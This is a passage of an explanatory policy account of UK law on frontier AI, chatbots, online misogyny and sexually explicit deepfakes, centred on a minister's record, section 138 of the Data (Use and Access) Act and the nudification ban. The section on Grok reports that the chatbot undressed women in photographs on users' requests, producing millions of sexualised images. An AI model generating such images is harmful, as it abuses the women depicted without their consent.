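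Burnham's arrival in July 2026 did not revive the bill. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that Kanishka Narayan, Burnham's AI minister, would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. John Buyers, an AI lawyer, told Breese that this was an overstatement. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, but that does not amount to a ban on developing models. Copyright law would also be a poor substitute for the pledge, because it does not address whether a model is safe.

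On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human abilities. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government declined. The bill does not fulfil Labour's manifesto promise, which was to regulate the companies building the most powerful models.

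The government came closer with an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as energy, health and water. In a written statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said ministers were considering how that regime could deal with AI cyber attacks and loss of control. They tabled the amendment a week later. Smith (2026), in the hostile commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. On Smith's reading, the amendment could cover a developer if an energy company or data centre used its model. That would resemble part of Kyle's plan, except that coverage would depend on who relies on the model rather than how capable it is. The Bill had not become law by the end of November.

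On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The institute that Kyle had promised to put into law, now called the AI Security Institute, still relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. The MPs identified ten gaps, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, a gap Kyle had promised to fill three years earlier.

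Burnham proposed four international guardrails on 30 November, including rapid reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that when MPs asked him about an AI bill, he said international principles should come first and gave no timetable.

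Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further in an interview and rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that Britain might lose access to technology built in the United States and China if it legislated alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026).

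Some evidence supports the worry about access. Smith cited research which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU, which has a general AI law. But the UK had no such law, so regulation of frontier models cannot explain all of the delay. Labour could also have weighed the same worry in 2023, when it made the promise.

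Davies-Jones's criticisms of the Conservatives now apply fairly well to Labour. She had complained of consultations and road maps that would take up to two years. Nearly two and a half years after the King's Speech, Labour had no bill and no date for one. In November 2026, replying to a committee that wanted comprehensive AI legislation, the government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, as Scully had in 2023. Davies-Jones has been bound by collective responsibility for almost all of the time since the King's Speech.

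### Chatbots and the Online Safety Act

Because there was no AI law, the Online Safety Act was the main statute available for dealing with harmful output from generative AI. The Act already covered AI-generated posts on social networks, and a chatbot that searches the web may count as a search service. The Act was harder to apply to a chatbot that answers one person in private from its own model, because no other user posts or sees anything and there may be no search.

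Ofcom indicated that the Act probably already covered AI-generated content, but doubts remained about whether it covered all AI systems, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Parliament had meant the Act to be future-proof, as Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* observes.

Davies-Jones had pressed for a law that could adapt. Her June 2022 clause on deepfakes would have made ministers report on that fast-developing technology, and in December 2022 she preferred a flexible list of harmful content to a fixed one. In June 2023 she told the Commons that the government "must work harder to ensure that our laws are keeping pace". None of this was a proposal on chatbots. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, after most of the Commons' detailed work on the Bill. She mentioned it once in her June 2023 speech, to point out that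 much AI technology was years or decades old, and did not ask how the Bill would treat it.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 addressed the gap. It received royal assent on 29 April, according to the government's page *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and lets the Secretary of State make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) said chatbots were "set to be brought into scope", because their duties depend on regulations that ministers still had to write. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reported prematurely that chatbots such as Grok, which is built into X, now had to protect users from illegal material.

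A second law passed on the same day, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, lets ministers restrict children's access to certain internet services. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act adopted*, this Act, like the first, brought chatbots under the online safety regime. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* treats both Acts as giving ministers powers that they were expected to use later.

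The Lords had wanted something more immediate, and in March 2026 they voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content. Clyde & Co lists this offence as part of the final Act, but RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), published in June, still called it a proposal and saw "no immediate risk for AI developers". The Act's power to make regulations is safer to rely on. It allows ministers to close the gap for illegal content without another Act, but the extent of a chatbot company's duties depends on what ministers put in the regulations.

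## Online misogyny and sexually explicit deepfakes

At the Online Safety Bill's report stage on 12 July 2022, Davies-Jones asked the Commons to name violence against women and girls in the Bill as a "priority harm". Labour's new clause 3 would have applied the Bill's strongest powers to content that constitutes, encourages or promotes such violence. In a speech recorded by Parallel Parliament (2022), she called the subject "extremely close to my heart" and said she also wanted a code of practice on it later.

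Maria Miller, a Conservative who shared her concern, replied that Ofcom could already write such a code, so a promise from Ofcom might make the amendment unnecessary. Damian Collins, who had been the minister for only a few days, said that rejecting the clause would not leave women unprotected, because the Bill already covered this kind of abuse. The Bill did cover crimes such as threats and stalking, but the clause went further, because content can "promote" violence without breaking any law. The Commons rejected the clause by 292 votes to 226, according to Vaz (2022).

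The Lords later secured a compromise. The Act requires Ofcom to publish guidance on content and activity that disproportionately affect women and girls, but a platform can ignore the guidance without breaching the Act.

On 17 January 2023, Davies-Jones helped deliver a petition of about 90,000 signatures to Downing Street, as the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *93000 people call for the online safety bill to address violence* (2023) describes. In the Commons that day, she listed "misogyny and the incel culture" among the harms that algorithms were amplifying and the Bill did not cover. "Incel" is short for "involuntary celibate", a label used by men who cannot find a partner and often blame women for it. Collins, by then a backbencher, objected that the Bill covered everything that met the criminal threshold. Davies-Jones answered that this was the problem, since much of the material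 was harmful but legal.

She spoke more about incel culture on mainstream platforms than about the forums where incels gather. Evidence to MPs, published by UK Parliament, suggests this was a sensible priority. Jacob Davey, who researches extremism, told them that an incel forum typically has thousands of active members, while the influencer Andrew Tate can regularly reach millions of people.

### Andrew Tate and schoolboys

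Tate, a former kickboxer, built a following of millions with videos claiming that women are men's property and belong at home. On 11 January 2023 Davies-Jones asked the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, what he was doing about "misogyny and incel culture and the radicalisation of young men". She said teachers had to write their own materials to "re-educate boys who are being brainwashed online", and asked him to fund that work. Sunak mentioned £2 billion of extra school funding and the Bill's protections for children, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2023). He did not mention Tate or misogyny. Davies-Jones later said she had received death and rape threats after raising Tate in Parliament.

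Sunak's answer was better than it sounded, because ministers had removed the "legal but harmful" duties only for adults. The duties to protect children remained, and the Act's list of content harmful to children includes abuse and incitement to hatred based on sex. Most of the boys Davies-Jones was worried about were under 18. Her objection still applies to milder material, because a video telling boys that women should stay at home may not count as abuse or incitement.

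Eight days later she led an adjournment debate, a short debate at the end of the day's business on a subject an MP has asked to raise. She said it was only her second, and that the first had been about misogyny in sport. In Parallel Parliament's *Tackling Misogyny in Schools Debate* (2023), she quoted a teacher who had watched well-behaved boys aged 11 to 16 slowly take on Tate's attitudes. Some said women belonged in the kitchen, and others commented publicly on girls' looks and sexual behaviour. Davies-Jones also described the "manosphere", a loose collection of sites about masculinity that oppose feminism, and said parts of it had moved close to the far right.

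Her remedies that day were for schools. She wanted England to copy the Welsh government's training and classroom resources. She cited a Sex Education Forum poll of 1,000 people aged 16 and 17, in which 37 per cent said they had learned nothing at school about power imbalances in relationships. The poll supports her case for better lessons, but it cannot show that they would change the minds of boys who admire Tate.

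### Whether algorithms lead boys to extreme material

Davies-Jones blamed the way platforms choose what people see. She told the recommitted committee in December 2022 that people were being led to "really extreme, vile content", and called the internet "a rabbit warren". She gave her fullest account in a PoliticsHome article, *The Online Safety Bill must be strengthened to protect women and girls*. She argued that platforms look for audiences likely to be receptive, that this often rewards extreme opinions, and that their business models promote such content to young people "who would never seek it out".

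In the same debates, Collins, as minister in October 2022, explained that TikTok profiles its users and recommends videos that will keep them watching, because free apps make their money from advertising. Kirsty Blackman of the SNP gave the example of boys who watched one Tate clip on TikTok and were then shown more and more (Parallel Parliament). Collins and Davies-Jones therefore largely agreed about how recommendation worked, but disagreed about whether the law should deal with misogyny that was not a crime.

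Two experiments published in 2024 support much of her account. In one, researchers at Dublin City University set up ten accounts on blank phones, five on TikTok and five on YouTube Shorts, and recorded what the platforms recommended. Every account posing as a boy or young man received anti-feminist or other extreme content within 23 minutes, whether or not it had looked for any. After two to three hours of viewing, about three-quarters of the recommended videos were toxic by the researchers' definition.

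A team from University College London and the University of Kent tested whether TikTok recommended more misogynistic content over time. They interviewed young people who watched or made radical content, used the interviews to invent several types of teenage boy, and set up an account for each type with interests such as loneliness or self-improvement. Over five days, the share of recommended videos with misogynistic content rose from 13 to 56 per cent.

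These are small experiments with invented users, and the researchers decided which videos the accounts lingered on. A 2023 study by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, which tracked the YouTube viewing of 1,181 American adults in 2020, found a different pattern. People who watched extremist channels mostly subscribed to them already or arrived through links from elsewhere, and they tended to have expressed resentment about gender or race beforehand. YouTube seldom recommended such channels to anyone else.

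The American study covered adults and longer videos, so it does not refute the experiments on teenagers' short-video feeds. Good evidence supports Davies-Jones's claim that platforms show this material to boys who have not asked for it. The studies do not support her word "brainwashed", because none of them measured whether the videos changed viewers' beliefs.

### From sharing deepfakes to making them

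As a minister, Davies-Jones has focused mostly on people who abuse women's images. The Online Safety Act had already made it an offence to share an intimate image without consent, or to threaten to. Those offences came into force on 31 January 2024 and cover deepfakes, because they also apply to images that only appear to show the victim. Sharing such an image without consent carries up to six months in prison, or up to two years if the sender wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification.

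Making a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult woman was not an offence if the maker didn't share it. In spring 2024 the Conservative government proposed to change that, but its bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the election. Labour's manifesto also promised a ban.

On 7 January 2025 Davies-Jones set out how Labour would keep the promise in a written statement, *Intimate Image Abuse and Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*. She said that a Crime and Policing Bill, due later that year, would make it a crime to create a sexually explicit deepfake without consent. The bill would also replace two voyeurism offences with broader ones on taking intimate images. As an example of conduct that was not yet an offence, she described a man who photographs his partner undressed without her consent in order to humiliate her.

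Rebecca Hitchen of the End Violence Against Women Coalition welcomed the plan but pointed out that it had no timetable. She told Lynch (2025), in *Labour to crack down on deepfakes and sharing of illicit intimate images*, that campaigners were waiting to hear whether the new offence would:

- depend on the victim's consent and not on the offender's intent
- cover asking someone else to make an image
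- be a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, which would oblige platforms to act against it

The government dealt with the timing within weeks by moving the creation offence into the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was already before the Lords. Another justice minister, Sarah Sackman, announced the move. It saved time, as the offence came into force nearly three months before the Crime and Policing Bill became law.

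### What section 138 makes a crime

Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains the final version of the offence, which applies in England and Wales. The law speaks of a "purported intimate image" and makes no mention of any particular technology. The prosecution has to prove that:

- the defendant intentionally created the image, or asked someone else to create it
- the image appears to be a photograph or film of a real person in an intimate state
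- the person appears to be an adult
- that person did not consent, and the defendant did not reasonably believe that they had

Suppose a man copies a holiday photograph of an adult colleague from her Instagram page and deliberately uses an app to create a realistic picture of her naked, without her consent. He cannot reasonably believe that she consented just because she posted the original publicly. He has committed the offence even if he shows the picture to nobody, and whether he made it for pleasure, out of spite or as a joke.

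A man who asks a friend to make a sexually explicit deepfake of a colleague without her consent commits the requesting offence, even if the friend refuses. If he makes it himself and sends it to the office to humiliate her, he also commits the more serious sharing offence. If the colleague is 17, the older law on indecent images of children applies, which carries heavier penalties.

Some press reports in January 2025 said that people who made deepfakes would face two years in prison. The government's press release, *Government crackdown on explicit deepfakes*, gave that figure for different offences: taking a real intimate image without consent, and installing equipment to do so. The maximum penalty for making a deepfake, or asking for one, is six months in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. Only a magistrates' court can try the offence, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*,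 a research paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026).

That is lenient compared with the other countries Bailie examined. The maximum sentence for making such an image is one year in the Netherlands, three in the Australian state of Victoria and seven in South Korea, which also punishes people for possessing or viewing one. The offence in England and Wales is broad, however, because prosecutors do not have to prove a motive.

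### How peers changed the offence

The government's first draft was narrower than the Act. As described in Solicitors Journal's *New law strengthens protection for victims of sexually explicit deepfakes*, it applied only if the maker acted for gratification or to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, and the punishment was a fine. The Act has no test of motive, also covers requests for deepfakes, and allows a prison sentence.

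Much of the credit belongs to peers, especially Charlotte Owen, a Conservative who sits in the Lords as Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge. Her own bill, introduced in September 2024, months before Davies-Jones's statement, proposed an offence based on consent that also covered requests for such images. She then pressed the same points on the Data Bill, with support from several parties. She argued that if prosecutors had to prove why a man made an image, he could say that he was only trying out an app.

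The Law Commission advised in 2022 against making it a crime to create an intimate image without sharing it. It doubted that the harm was serious enough, and it expected the law to be difficult to enforce because victims might never learn that the images existed. Davies-Jones answered the first point in a letter to the Commons Justice Committee, arguing that the creation of an image, "and the fear that they may be shared", can itself do lasting harm. Her answer holds for a woman who discovers the image, but it does not resolve the difficulty of enforcing the law when the victim never finds out.

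### The delay and the Grok images

The Data (Use and Access) Act received royal assent on 19 June 2025, but section 138, which made it an offence to create intimate deepfakes without consent, needed separate regulations to bring it into force. Ministers did not make them for months. On 16 December Davies-Jones told MPs that "we have criminalised the creation of intimate deepfakes without consent", according to Westminster Brief's *Online Misogyny* (2025), but nobody could yet be prosecuted for the offence.

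Around the new year, X users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. On 12 January 2026 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told MPs that the creation offence would come into force that week and that she would make it a priority offence.

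Davies-Jones signed the regulations on 15 January, and they took effect on 6 February, nearly eight months after royal assent. Her letter to the committee that day, *Commencement of Offences Relating to the Creation of Deepfake Intimate Images*, referred to "intense public concern in recent weeks" but did not name Grok. The timing suggests that the scandal hurried ministers along, and campaigners could fairly ask why they had not acted before it.

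Because of the delay, anyone who used Grok to make an intimate image in early January could be prosecuted only under older laws, such as the ban on sharing, since a new offence does not apply to acts committed before it is in force. The sharing ban fit poorly because the user typed the request but Grok's own account published the picture. The offence of requesting an image fits this case much better, but it had been passed and was not yet in force.

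Even if section 138 had been in force, it would not have covered everything Grok produced. An intimate state includes nudity, sexual acts and, in most cases, a person shown in underwear. It generally excludes what people ordinarily wear in public, so it may be lawful to make an altered picture of a woman in a normal bikini, even if she finds it humiliating. Davies-Jones claimed too much when she wrote in her letter that the new and existing offences together would "comprehensively address" the abuse, though she also promised to keep the law under review.

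### Policing

A broad offence does little for victims if the police do not investigate. The domestic abuse charity Refuge obtained figures from 24 police forces for January 2019 to July 2022, before the new laws. The forces had recorded 13,860 intimate image offences, and only 4 per cent had led to a charge or summons. Those figures cover the older offences, mostly involving real images, so they do not measure how well section 138 is working.

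Campaigners say the problem has continued. On 7 October 2026, #NotYourPorn, the Centre for Women's Justice and the law firm Leigh Day submitted a super-complaint, a formal complaint about a pattern of failure across policing. #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint* uses police data and testimony from more than 100 survivors to argue that forces are failing victims of image-based abuse. People who join such a complaint are more likely than others to have had a bad experience, so the testimony is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it happens.

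### The nudification ban

The creation offence punishes people who use nudification tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude, while the ban on the tools themselves is aimed at suppliers. In a letter of 10 March 2026, *Ministry of Justice Update*, Davies-Jones told the Justice Committee that the ban would "target the firms and individuals providing and supplying such tools". Targeting suppliers makes sense because one app can serve thousands of users, whom the police would otherwise have to find one at a time.

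The letter described the banned products as tools "designed to create" intimate images without consent. That wording fits an app sold for digitally undressing women better than it fits Grok, a general-purpose chatbot that people used to make such images. A ban that depends on what a tool was designed to do would leave products like Grok to be regulated mainly under the Online Safety Act and the newer powers over chatbots.

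Davies-Jones's letter lists the ban and the creation offence as joint responsibilities of the Home Office, the technology department and the Ministry of Justice. By December 2026 the government counted the ban among the steps it had taken.

### Images that are not intimate

Her own department was solely responsible for another promise in that letter, to gather evidence on misogynistic abuse that existing offences may miss. It did so on 2 December 2026, four months after her return to government. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) says that the images "do not necessarily need to be intimate in nature", and gives these examples:

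- reposting an ordinary photograph of a woman from social media with sexualised or degrading comments
- uploading photographs to websites without consent in order to humiliate or exploit the women in them
- altering a woman's image with AI and sharing it alongside derogatory remarks
- using footage from smart glasses to shame or harass women online

Davies-Jones said technology was giving abusers new opportunities and that "we must make sure that our protections keep pace". The call is open for eight weeks and does not propose an offence.

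A law on non-intimate images would be harder to write than section 138. Almost nobody has a good reason to make a realistic nude of a woman who has not agreed to it, so lack of consent is a workable test. But people publish ordinary photographs without consent all the time, in news reports, satire and arguments about politicians, so the law would have to consider the comment beside the picture or the poster's purpose. Parliament had the same difficulty with the harmful communications offence, which Davies-Jones had wanted to keep. An offence limited to repeated or coordinated targeting would pose less risk to free speech, but harassment law already covers some of that behaviour.

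Janaya Walker, co-executive director of the End Violence Against Women Coalition, welcomed the call but wanted the government to look beyond criminal law. She asked for easier ways for victims to sue, stronger regulation of platforms, and action on "the business models that profit" from abuse. Davies-Jones had also blamed those business models when in opposition. The ministry's announcement concentrates on perpetrators and how technology helps them, and contains no commitment to change how platforms recommend content.
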